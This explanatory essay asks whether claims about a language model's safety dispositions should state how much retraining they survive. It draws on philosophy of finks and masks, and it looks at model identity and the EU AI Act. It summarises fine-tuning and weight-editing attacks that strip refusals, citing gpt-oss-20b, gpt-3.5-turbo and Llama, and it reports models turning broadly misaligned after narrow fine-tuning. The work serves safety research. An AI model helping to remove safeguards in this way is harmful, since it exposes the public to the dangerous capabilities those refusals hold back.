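# Whether claims about an AI model's dispositions should be tied to a modification budget

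## What are a model's dispositions, and what would a modification budget add?

In AI safety, a disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as refusing requests for help with a crime. Before releasing a model, developers measure its dispositions by giving it test prompts and grading the answers, and they publish the scores in a safety report. Anyone who can retrain the model afterwards can change those tendencies, often cheaply. A modification budget is a stated limit on the compute, data, access, skill and number of attempts available for changing a model. If a safety claim included one, readers would know how much the model could be changed with the claim still holding true.

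The language model gpt-oss-20b shows the problem. OpenAI released it for anyone to download in August 2025. The accompanying safety report, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), says that on OpenAI's standard test of requests that its policies forbid, the model avoided unsafe answers between 94.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the category. Scores were lower on a harder set of longer conversations, down to 65.6% for non-violent crime. Six months later, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft trained the model briefly on a single, fairly mild prompt (*GRP-Obliteration*, 2026). Its compliance with the harmful requests in Sorry-Bench, a test that spans 44 categories of harm, rose from 13% to 93%. On three other tests compliance rose from roughly zero to above 90%, and on a fourth it reached only 46%. The model stayed useful. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from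 79% to 82%, though its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 59%.

The original report showed how one exact version of the model answered those prompts. OpenAI was open about this, describing its scores as "default performance" and warning that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals. So the Microsoft result doesn't contradict the report. But readers couldn't tell from the refusal scores whether removing the refusals would take a well-funded laboratory or one prompt. Microsoft (2026), which covered 15 models, argued that the results of current safety training can be more fragile than teams assume once somebody adapts the model, though it did not call that training ineffective.

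### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model has about 21 billion weights, takes up roughly 13 gigabytes, and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time. The model's tendency to refuse requests and its knowledge of chemistry are stored in the same weights, and a person who can write to the file can alter either.

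A checkpoint is one exact set of weights, saved at one moment. A product name can cover several checkpoints, and their behaviour can differ. OpenAI lists two dated versions of GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from November. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI updated GPT-4o again in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling in July 2026 as two checkpoints, a full one that needs 2 terabytes of graphics memory and a compressed one that needs 600 gigabytes. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has a single column of scores for "Inkling".

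Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. It is cheap because someone else has already paid for the original training. Training the larger gpt-oss model took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of processor time, almost ten times as much as the smaller one. By contrast, Casper and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning away even fairly resistant safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

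Some methods cut the cost further by leaving the original weights alone. The best known, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. LoRA takes less time and infrastructure than ordinary fine-tuning but often produces lower-quality output, though Thinking Machines says its own version comes close to ordinary fine-tuning (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A model modified with LoRA can behave quite differently even though all the weights the developer tested are unchanged.

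Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards, whether intentional or accidental. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental tampering among the risks of open release, because fine-tuning on harmless and commonly used datasets can erode a model's refusals.

People can also tamper with a model without training it. The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism scored Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 on a test of refusals, and a copy at about 3 after somebody edited the refusal pattern out of its weights. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, free tools can make that edit to a small model in minutes. A budget that counted only training steps would count this edit as zero steps, which is one reason to define the budget more broadly.

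### Who can change the weights

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the release back. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using or sharing the copies.

Altered copies are just as easy to share. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that removing a model's refusals does not in itself make it harmful, since refusals also block useful work. His objection seems fair, but the count still complicates any estimate of what it takes to modify a model, because once one person has removed the safeguards, everyone else can download the result.

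The company behind a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the answers. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains and hosts a customised version. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced this service for one of its main models. In 2023, a team from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM had already used fine-tuning to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They paid $0.20 to fine-tune it on ten harmful examples, and the resulting model answered nearly any harmful request. The team's account, Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), concluded that offering fine-tuning brings a closed model's risks closer to those of an open one.

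OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers cannot start new training jobs. Thinking Machines, by contrast, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats such services as a stage between ordinary access and open release, because the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. Access therefore belongs in a modification budget alongside compute and data. Someone who wants to train a model on ten harmful examples must get them past the provider's monitoring if they use a service, but not if they have the weights on their own disk.

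### Disposition and capability

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, or when somebody makes it try. A model might have learned from its training text how to defeat a certain lock, but decline to help with any question about it. That model has the capability and a disposition not to use it. A second model that never saw the text lacks the capability. A black-box evaluation, which examines only inputs and outputs, may score both as perfectly safe. Retraining them to answer reveals the difference, because the first model only has to stop declining, while the second has to learn how to defeat the lock.

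The gpt-oss model seems to have lost a habit of refusing. One mild prompt cannot have taught it the content of 44 categories of harm, so its new answers must have drawn on what the weights already held. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between what a model will refuse and what it could produce.

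O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a model ignorant of biological hazards by filtering text about them out of its training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring the missing capabilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after the main training. However, Casper and colleagues point out that such a model could still answer questions about biological threats if given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

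The distinction already shapes how developers decide on releases. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of refusals. Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of the model to comply instead of refuse, and tested them for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. These versions did no better than models already available for download, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. It also wrote that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. The company therefore based its decision mainly on the capabilities of the fine-tuned versions rather than on the refusal score.

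Thinking Machines did not report how much training Inkling's refusals had withstood, and it hardly needed to, because the capability they restricted was unremarkable. But when a model can do something dangerous that other available models cannot, its refusals matter a great deal, and so does the amount of training needed to remove them.

### The proposal and its rivals

The proposal is to replace "model M is safe" with a budget-indexed claim of the form "model M's harmfulness score does not exceed the harm threshold under modifications within the modification budget B". The harm threshold is the highest score at which the model still counts as safe.

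Suppose the harm threshold is compliance with 20% of the requests in Sorry-Bench. With a modification budget of zero, gpt-oss-20b complies with 13% and passes, but with a budget of one prompt and a short training run, it complies with 93% and fails. OpenAI's report gave only zero-budget results for refusals.

A usable claim also needs a utility constraint, which requires the modified model to keep most of its general ability. Otherwise, a modification that made the model produce nonsense might count as a successful attack or as proof of robustness, depending on how the grader scores nonsense. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for open-weight models, applies such a constraint. For each attack on each of 21 models, it records the worst harmfulness reached with at most a 10% loss on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

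Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, no model with a dangerous capability to release is safe under all modifications, and calling a model "safe unmodified" doesn't distinguish fragile safeguards from sturdy ones. A figure for how much modification it takes to undo the safeguards could distinguish them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes a similar measure for attacks that use prompts and leave the weights alone. It plots the risk of a harmful answer against the compute an attacker uses. In one comparison, an attack succeeded about equally often against two variants of a model, but needed about 11 trillion more arithmetic operations against one of them before the risk reached 50%. The usual success rate would have missed this difference. But 11 trillion operations is a trivial amount of computing, so a measurable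 difference may not be enough to stop anyone.

Against the budget stand two other views of what a safety claim is about.

One view ties the claim to the exact checkpoint. OpenAI's scores were true of the weights it released, the Microsoft team made different weights, and whoever makes a new checkpoint should test it again. OpenAI's phrase "default performance" fits this view, as does Microsoft's advice that teams run safety evaluations whenever they adapt a model. A supporter of budgets would reply that how easily the original model can be changed is a fact about that model, and that people deciding whether to release it need to know this. The *Singapore Consensus* leans toward this second position for open-weight models. It says a worst-case assessment requires looking at the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning, which it calls uncommon in practice.

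The other view is that safety belongs to the deployed system rather than the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of a phishing email. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to follow a link. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which is never shown to the model, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. The attacker does not modify the model, so a large B gives no protection. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, connect this view to older engineering practice, in which assessors judge a self-driving car's safety on particular roads and at particular speed limits.

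Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse imagery, where the content is wrong whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, and that blanket rules in either direction don't help.

Open-weight release poses a practical problem for the system view. OpenAI called its gpt-oss report a "model card" rather than a "system card" because many other parties would build and maintain the systems around the models. On the day of release, no single deployed system existed for a safety claim to describe.

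## Is a model safe if light retraining would make it unsafe?

Some researchers who study fine-tuning attacks argue that a model is unsafe if somebody can easily remove its safeguards, however safe it is when people use it as released. Rosati and colleagues (2024) call this the "vulnerability argument" in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, and describe such a model as "fundamentally unsafe". FAR.AI took a similar position in *Illusory Safety* (2025), calling the guardrails of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, "illusory". FAR.AI's researchers removed R1's safeguards without spoiling the quality of its answers, and reported the same weakness in closed models that customers could fine-tune.

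### The premise that does the work

Rosati and colleagues give the argument in a single sentence, as a reason to invest in defences, before they set out formal conditions that a defence should meet. Spelled out as premises and a conclusion, it might run like this:

1. Model M, as released, refuses harmful requests.
2. Somebody can easily retrain M so that it complies with them.
3. If somebody can easily make a model harmful, that model is already unsafe.
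4. Therefore M is unsafe.

Both sides can accept premise 1 for the sake of argument. Premise 2 is an empirical claim that is true of many models. For gpt-oss-20b, training on a single mild prompt was enough. The key step is premise 3, where the argument moves from what M could become to a conclusion about what M is now.

Without the word "easily", premise 3 would class every model as unsafe, because with enough data and computing power somebody could turn even a file of random numbers into a harmful model. Rosati and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the attacker lacks the resources to train a large model from scratch. So the vulnerability argument already contains a modification budget, although the one-sentence version doesn't give its size. Raising that budget far enough would change any checkpoint's classification from safe to unsafe, even though its weights stayed the same.

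Even with a budget specified, premise 3 isn't obviously true. A blacksmith could sharpen a steel bar into a blade in an afternoon, but nobody would call the bar a weapon yet. A bottle of pills with a cap that any toddler can open is unsafe even while the cap is on. Both objects are one easy change away from being dangerous, but we judge them differently, perhaps because the bottle already has the pills in it, or perhaps because the house has a toddler in it and no blacksmith. To judge a model, we need to know what is already inside it if the first explanation is right, and who can get access to it if the second is.

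### Live wires and fragile glasses

Philosophers have spent decades on what it takes for an object to have a disposition. The traditional answer is the simple conditional analysis, which Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, states before attacking it. In slightly different words:

At time t, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if s happened to it at t.

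On this account, a glass is fragile because it would break if struck. Refusal tests follow the same pattern, with a harmful request as the stimulus and a refusal as the response.

Neither Lewis nor the philosophers who answered him discuss language models in these papers. Applying their ideas to checkpoints is an extrapolation they might not accept.

The philosopher C. B. Martin used an imaginary device called an electro-fink to refute the simple analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) describes the device as attached to a dead wire, which it makes live when it senses that a conductor is about to touch it. Current would flow if you touched the wire, so the simple analysis counts the wire as live, even though it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead the moment anything touches it. Lewis points out that the reverse version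 could simply be a fast circuit-breaker.

Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the stimulus that should trigger it would instead remove it. The dead wire is the reverse case, because it lacks a disposition that the stimulus would give it. The wire is also unsafe even though it isn't live, so an electrician could truthfully say that it is dead and that nobody should touch it.

Lewis's example is a sorcerer who has grown fond of a fragile glass. He does nothing to the glass but watch it, ready to cast a spell that toughens it the instant anything hits it. The glass would not break if struck, so by the simple analysis it isn't fragile. But Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two objects that are exactly alike internally and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The sorcerer's glass is an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production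 line, and those are fragile. Lewis concludes that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, and that it is protected by a disposition of the sorcerer.

His repaired analysis looks at the property underneath the disposition, which he calls its causal basis. Simplified a little, x is disposed to respond to s with r if and only if:

- x now has some intrinsic property B; and
- if s happened and x kept B for long enough, then s and B together would cause r, with no other internal property of x needed to complete the cause.

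The supposition that x keeps B handles the case of the sorcerer. If the glass were struck and kept its molecular structure, it would break, so it is fragile. The requirement that B complete the cause excludes a glass that has only half of what it needs to break and would gain the other half on being struck. The half it has would contribute to the breaking, but the glass isn't fragile yet.

For a language model, B would be whatever in the weights turns a harmful request into a refusal. Interpretability research has found a candidate for at least part of B. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found, in each model it studied, a single direction in the internal activations that strongly mediates refusal. Suppressing that direction suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. This over-refusal suggests that the direction is only part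 of B, because a model that refuses everything isn't responding to harm. The model also has to detect that the request is harmful. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), earlier studies suggest that this information can survive fine-tuning that eliminates refusals. Retraining may therefore remove one part of B and leave another intact. On Lewis's analysis, losing one part would be enough to end the disposition.

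A model can be disposed to refuse harmful requests even if light retraining would remove that disposition. Before Microsoft's researchers retrained gpt-oss-20b, its weights had a property that made it refuse most harmful requests, and the model kept that property for the few seconds it took to answer. The original checkpoint was therefore disposed to refuse, and the retraining changed the property that produced the refusals.

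Retraining isn't a finkish case, because in a finkish case the stimulus itself sets off the change, and asking a model for help with a crime doesn't retrain it. Retraining is more like Lewis's example of glass-blowers, who anneal a newly made joint to make it less fragile. The joint really was fragile before it was annealed, even though it is less fragile now. If "unsafe" means "disposed to give harmful answers", then on Lewis's analysis premise 3 is false.

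A model can still resemble the dead wire, though. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of a model and retrains it whenever it refuses them. That person can reliably get harmful answers, even though the model has no disposition to comply until it is retrained. By Lewis's reasoning about the sorcerer, the relevant disposition is the owner's. That fits common sense about who is guilty, but it doesn't protect anyone the owner and model might hurt together.

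### Is refusal only a mask?

A defender of the vulnerability argument can reply that the disposition that matters is the harmful one, which the model had all along and refusal training only masked. Philosophers say that something "masks" a disposition when it blocks the response but leaves the disposition in place. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, although it won't break if you drop it. On this reading, refusal training acts like the packing, and fine-tuning removes it.

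People in the field apply this picture to AI. In *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, Berg and Rosenblatt (2025) report that twenty minutes and $10 of credits on OpenAI's developer platform were enough to get GPT-4o to write fantasies about America's downfall. They concluded that "disturbing tendencies lie beneath" its safety training. They add that some researchers call language models "shoggoths", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. In a 2026 post, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the "masked shoggoth" at one end of a range of views, where the underlying model has its own agency and only playacts the helpful assistant. The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* notes that Anthropic leaves open how far the assistant character accounts for what the model does.

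The model certainly had the capabilities needed to give harmful answers before it was retrained, but a locksmith who can open your front door isn't thereby disposed to burgle you. The refusals were a mask only if they held back a standing tendency towards harmful answers. Light retraining doesn't show that the model had this tendency, because the retraining could have created it from capabilities that were already there.

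The mask reading, which holds that a small change reveals a model's underlying disposition, also has trouble with changes in the other direction. OpenAI studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, and found that further training on correct information could push a model back towards helpful behaviour. The mask reading would then imply that the original model was misaligned underneath and that the misaligned model it became was helpful underneath. It seems simpler to say that a little training can move a model between several dispositions. A believer in the mask could still object if removing good behaviour turned out to take much less training than restoring it.

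The fact that the refusals came last in training is also only weak evidence that they mask an unsafe model. Most adults have learned not to hit people as they did when they were toddlers, and we don't usually describe their restraint as a mask.

### Can a mask be part of the thing it masks?

What makes a model refuse is in its weights, along with everything else it has learned, unlike the packing material, which is outside the glass. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters.

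Sungho Choi and Toby Handfield think that a safeguard inside an object can change which dispositions the object has. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield (2008) changes Lewis's story so that the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, giving it an internal property that will turn it rubbery when something strikes it. Handfield doubts that this glass is fragile at all, and describes it as having an odd form of non-fragility. He also says that a soldier without armour is no longer vulnerable once a sorcerer has enchanted the soldier to grow scales before any blow lands. He explains that when we ascribe a disposition, we are judging the object's whole internal state, so anything added inside changes what we are judging.

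Choi suggests that people use two tests, asking whether the object would give the response and whether some exact duplicate, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The glass with a sorcerer standing guard passes the duplicate test because an unguarded duplicate would break. The enchanted glass fails both tests because every duplicate has the same enchantment.

A refusing model also fails both tests for a disposition to comply, because it refuses the request and so does every copy with the same weights under the same conditions. If Choi and Handfield are right, the mask reading misuses the word "disposition", and what its supporters call a masked harmful model is just a model that refuses.

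Randolph Clarke, Lauren Ashwell and several others take the other side. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) summarises two of Clarke's examples. In one, a strong man has an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. In the other, Clarke as a boy runs clear of the defenders in a football game and then drops the ball. Clarke thinks that he was able to score, but that his own tendency to fumble got in the way. Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks, and who takes dispositions like fragility to be intrinsic, should accept internal finks and masks too.

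Choi replies that this argument proves too much. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but a layer of oxide forms on its surface and stops the process. By the same argument, aluminium would be disposed to rust, with the oxide as an internal mask, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky, with their ability to fly as the mask. Choi asks what distinguishes these cases from Clarke's if aluminium and birds don't have these dispositions.

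Clarke and Ashwell's view allows the mask reading of a refusing model but doesn't establish it. That would also require finding a basis for harmful compliance that is present and intact while the model refuses. Even finding one wouldn't show that the disposition to refuse was fake, because Lewis allows that one object can have opposite dispositions at the same time. Premise 3 therefore needs other support, whichever side is right.

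Kittle proposes a resolution to the dispute that is also useful for AI, which is that a disposition isn't fully specified until somebody states the circumstances. A metallurgist who tests metal rods at 10 to 20 kelvin might classify some as disposed to break when dropped, but at home would say the same rods are not. These statements don't contradict each other because they assume different temperatures. Similarly, the bird isn't disposed to fall in ordinary air but is disposed to fall in a vacuum.

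By extension, a checkpoint could be disposed to refuse as downloaded and disposed to comply after a short training run. Such claims need a modification budget, which limits how much the model may be changed. A steel rod is disposed to break when dropped after somebody has sawn almost through it, but you learn nothing about the rod from this unless you know how much sawing it took.

Modification budgets are also relevant to how dispositions come in degrees. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would give the associated response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Refusal scores look like estimates of that proportion. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it is extremely hard to say how to count and weigh the cases. A budget settles which modified versions of a model count, but not how much weight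 each should get. A test suite like TamperBench avoids the weighting by reporting the worst result.

### The same weights on a locked server and in public

The discussion so far has considered only the pills. The toddler example suggests that some dispositions may depend on an object's surroundings.

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, argues that vulnerability is a disposition that can depend on things outside the object that has it. Suppose a foreign country owns and runs a city's air defense system from outside the city. If the country withdraws its protection, the city becomes vulnerable, although nothing inside it has changed. Similarly, a vulnerable object stops being vulnerable when someone builds a fortress around it. McKitrick also compares a person walking alone in Central Park at night with an exact duplicate surrounded by bodyguards, and finds it implausible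 that the two are equally vulnerable.

One objection is that the defences only mask the city's vulnerability, as packing masks a glass's fragility. McKitrick grants that a packed glass is still fragile, and that we call newborn babies vulnerable however well we protect them, but argues that outside protection reduces a city's vulnerability and doesn't merely hide it. Lewis would probably have disagreed. He describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. People who pick on Willie get hurt, but Lewis insists that the brother is the dangerous one. The Stanford Encyclopedia disagrees with Lewis that all dispositions are intrinsic, and Handfield finds McKitrick's examples compelling.

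McKitrick doesn't discuss AI, but a similar comparison can be made between two identical copies of a checkpoint, one on a locked server that offers no fine-tuning and the other on a public download site. Both refuse the same requests. An outsider would have to steal the server's copy to remove its refusals, while anyone with suitable hardware can remove them from the public copy. Premise 2 of the vulnerability argument is therefore true of the public copy and false, or much less true, of the server's copy. If "fundamentally unsafe" means that the fault lies in the weights alone, the argument doesn't support calling the model fundamentally unsafe.

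Outsiders can still retrain a closed model. If the company sells fine-tuning, customers can make the model less safe without meaning to, as Stanford HAI warned. A closed model can also be stolen, and Rosati and colleagues put theft in the same category as open release because in both cases the attacker has full access to the trained model.

Some aspect of a model's resistance to retraining does belong to its weights, and another of McKitrick's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, helps identify it. In this example, an object's weight is its disposition to produce a certain reading on a scale in the *local* gravitational field, and its mass is its disposition to produce that reading in a field of a *stated* strength. An astronaut who flies to the Moon changes weight but not mass.

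The amount of training needed to remove a model's refusals, given full access and a stated method, is the same for a copy on the company's server and a public copy, and a developer can measure it before release. How exposed the model is in practice depends on who can access it and what resources they have. That changes whenever the company opens a fine-tuning service or publishes the weights, or someone steals them.

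### If safety is not a property of the model at all

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), arguing that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningless without a specified context. Their phishing example depends on what the model can't see, and they add two more examples. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary biology, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all assistance with bioengineering. A propagandist doesn't need falsehoods, since according to research they cite, true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model could supply such misleading information by accurately summarising real news.

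They also argued that information about pathogens was already readily available and that the hard part was the laboratory work. They were writing about much weaker models than today's, so that judgement may no longer hold, but the point about context doesn't depend on it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the vulnerability argument and the developer's reassurance share a mistake, which is to call the weights unsafe or safe without saying who will use the model or where. Narayanan and Kapoor would protect the public mainly at the points where attacks arrive, with tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

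They say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures than to misuse, the essay's main subject. O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024), gives sensible advice about where to put safeguards, but it doesn't really address the claim that risk depends on context.

A better reply starts from a footnote in Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay. They discuss developers who decide that their image models should refuse to produce any nudity, because a model can't tell whether the person depicted has consented. They write that such developers can try to enforce the decision in the model, "at least for closed models". With that qualification, they concede that a refusal built into a model can be worth having, and that its worth depends on whether users can retrain the model. For that kind of content, somebody assessing the context would want to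 know how much retraining the refusal survives.

Risk can depend on context even if the model contributes something that it carries from one context to the next, just as an object's weight depends on where it is but engineers still need to know its mass. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that this contribution is not the whole of safety. They haven't shown that it is zero, and they say explicitly that testing and aligning models is not useless.

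### Having a disposition and keeping it

This suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. How a checkpoint behaves is one disposition, and how hard that behaviour is to change is another. The stimulus for the first is a request, while the stimulus for the second is a training run or some other modification. A safety report can state both without contradiction. Rosati and colleagues come close to saying this in their list of limitations, where they explain that they assume the model is already safe in use and aim to prevent people from undoing that safety.

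*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested models whose safety training used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On 40 harmful prompts, scored so that lower is safer, two of these models got 0.09 and 0.08. After they were fine-tuned on 400 harmless conversations, their scores rose to 0.83 and 0.91. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with conventional refusal training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Someone choosing between the models by their original scores alone could not have foreseen this difference. The test was small and covered a few related models, but one clear case is enough to show that a model can behave safely and still become unsafe after light retraining.

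The same study shows that a model can resist one kind of change but not another. The researchers also edited the refusal pattern out of the weights directly. Checkpoints whose probes had been kept up to date during training barely moved, with changes between -0.03 and +0.07. These included the 0.09 checkpoint, which harmless fine-tuning had ruined. So a claim that a model is "hard to change" means little unless it specifies the kind of change, and a single durability score could mislead readers as badly as a single refusal score.

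Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one basis for fragility and immediately gain another. It would break, but the break wouldn't be a manifestation of the fragility it had before. Similarly, suppose a company fine-tunes a model for customer service and finishes by repeating the refusal training. The model refuses harmful requests before and after, but its original refusals may have disappeared in between. This is fine for the company's customers, but it isn't evidence that the original safeguards last. A developer who wants to claim that they do has to test the fine-tuned model without the repeated refusal training.

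Some would reject a clean split between having a disposition and keeping it. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) applies Aristotle's idea of *hexis*, a stable organisation of dispositions, to language models. Zare argues that inferring alignment requires more than approved outputs. It also requires evidence that the relevant dispositions stay stable under disturbance, in unfamiliar situations and when incentives change. On this view, durability is part of alignment. The way we ordinarily talk about people gives this view some support, since we wouldn't call somebody honest if they lied whenever it benefited them.

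But a bribe happens within a person's life, and an honest person who became a liar after brain surgery was still honest before it. Deliberate training on harmful examples looks like surgery. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations looks more like an ordinary week at work, and if that is enough to make a model harmful, Zare's refusal to call the model aligned is hard to dismiss. It is still accurate to say that such a model has a safe disposition but doesn't keep it, though the word "safe" summarizes that poorly.

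The vulnerability argument can be repaired by revising premise 3 along these lines: if someone with access to a model can make it harmful with little effort, then giving that person access is unsafe. The new premise leads to roughly the conclusion that Rosati and colleagues wanted when a model with dangerous capabilities is released publicly, but not when the same weights are on a locked server. Applying it requires knowing who will have access and how much effort the change takes.

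## Is a modified model still the same system?

A developer whose model turns harmful after retraining can argue that the retrained model is no longer its own. OpenAI could say this about the version of gpt-oss-20b that complied with almost every request, since Microsoft's researchers made that version and OpenAI never released or tested it. Whether the argument works depends on what counts as the same model.

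"The same" has two meanings that are easy to mix up. Two new copies of a paperback are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two books. If you lend a friend your car and it comes back with a dent, it is numerically identical to the car you lent, meaning it is still that one car, although it has changed.

The question is harder for models than for cars because the original model usually survives. Denting a car leaves no undented car behind, but after fine-tuning, the original checkpoint can still exist and refuse a request at the same moment that the altered copy complies with it. One thing can't do both under the same conditions, so the two checkpoints are numerically distinct. Thomas Hobbes added a similar complication to the ship of Theseus puzzle. He imagined that someone saved the planks the crew replaced and built a second ship from them.

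So anyone who still calls the two checkpoints "the same model" must be using "model" the way we use "novel", for something that can exist in many copies and editions. The dispute is then over which checkpoints count as editions of the same model.

### Four ways to count models

Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Somebody fine-tunes it on a million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels, and it stops refusing harmful requests but keeps its abilities.

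If a model is its exact weights, changing any of them makes a new model. This criterion is precise and easy to apply, since a computer can compare two files in seconds. But it is very strict, because rounding the weights to save memory makes a new model even if nobody could tell the difference in use.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar definition. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, searched the academic literature, and found that few sources define "AI model" clearly. They propose that a model is its trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and that a system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. The extra weights that LoRA adds belong to the model, because they are trained parameters and do nothing on their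 own. So someone who removes refusals with LoRA has changed the model, while someone who stops them with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, has changed only the system. These definitions help locate a change, but they don't settle how big a change makes a new model, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that they do.

Judging identity by descent gives the opposite answer. The fine-tuned model began as a copy of the original, so it is still the same model, as a revised edition is still the same novel. This fits how developers talk about updates. But a model would still be a descendant after another five trillion tokens of training, even if it had nothing recognisable in common with the original. If one customer trains a copy to write legal contracts and another trains a copy to write malware, both copies also descend from the same checkpoint, yet few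 people would call them the same model.

Whether a modified model behaves like the same system depends on which behaviours are measured. The fine-tuned model looks the same on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but nearly the opposite on a test of refusals. Averaged over ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare, it might look almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Pacchiardi and others to treat a modified model as new when its behaviour has changed enough, measured directly or through proxies. That seems closer to what a safety evaluator cares about, provided somebody picks the right behaviours. But similar behaviour can't be identity in the strict sense, because similarity doesn't carry through a series of changes. Each of a hundred small updates might leave a model much like its predecessor while the last version behaves nothing like the first.

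The remaining criterion is the role a model fills in a product. By this criterion, a company that puts the altered model into its customer-service chatbot, with the same name and job, still has the same chatbot. If a hobbyist uploads the same weights as an "uncensored" model, the model has a new role. The criterion suits products, because buyers care about the job being done, but it is a poor guide to dispositions, because a product can keep its name and purpose even if its model stops refusing requests.

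Which of the four criteria is best depends on the purpose. Exact weights is best for stating what somebody tested, and descent is better for finding out where a model came from. It would be a mistake to test under one criterion and advertise under another, as when a company measures one checkpoint and then claims that everything sold under its name is safe.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

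Lawmakers have to decide when a modified system counts as a new one, because they have to say who owes which duties. The EU AI Act regulates systems and models separately and sets a different threshold for each.

Under the AI Act, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, becomes its provider and takes on a provider's legal duties. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that regulators would judge a change against the system's initial conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is likely to be substantial if it was not foreseen in that assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

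In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system each year on new applications, or if the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Much depends on what the original assessment covered, so a provider can decide in advance how many later changes will count as substantial by writing a broad or narrow assessment.

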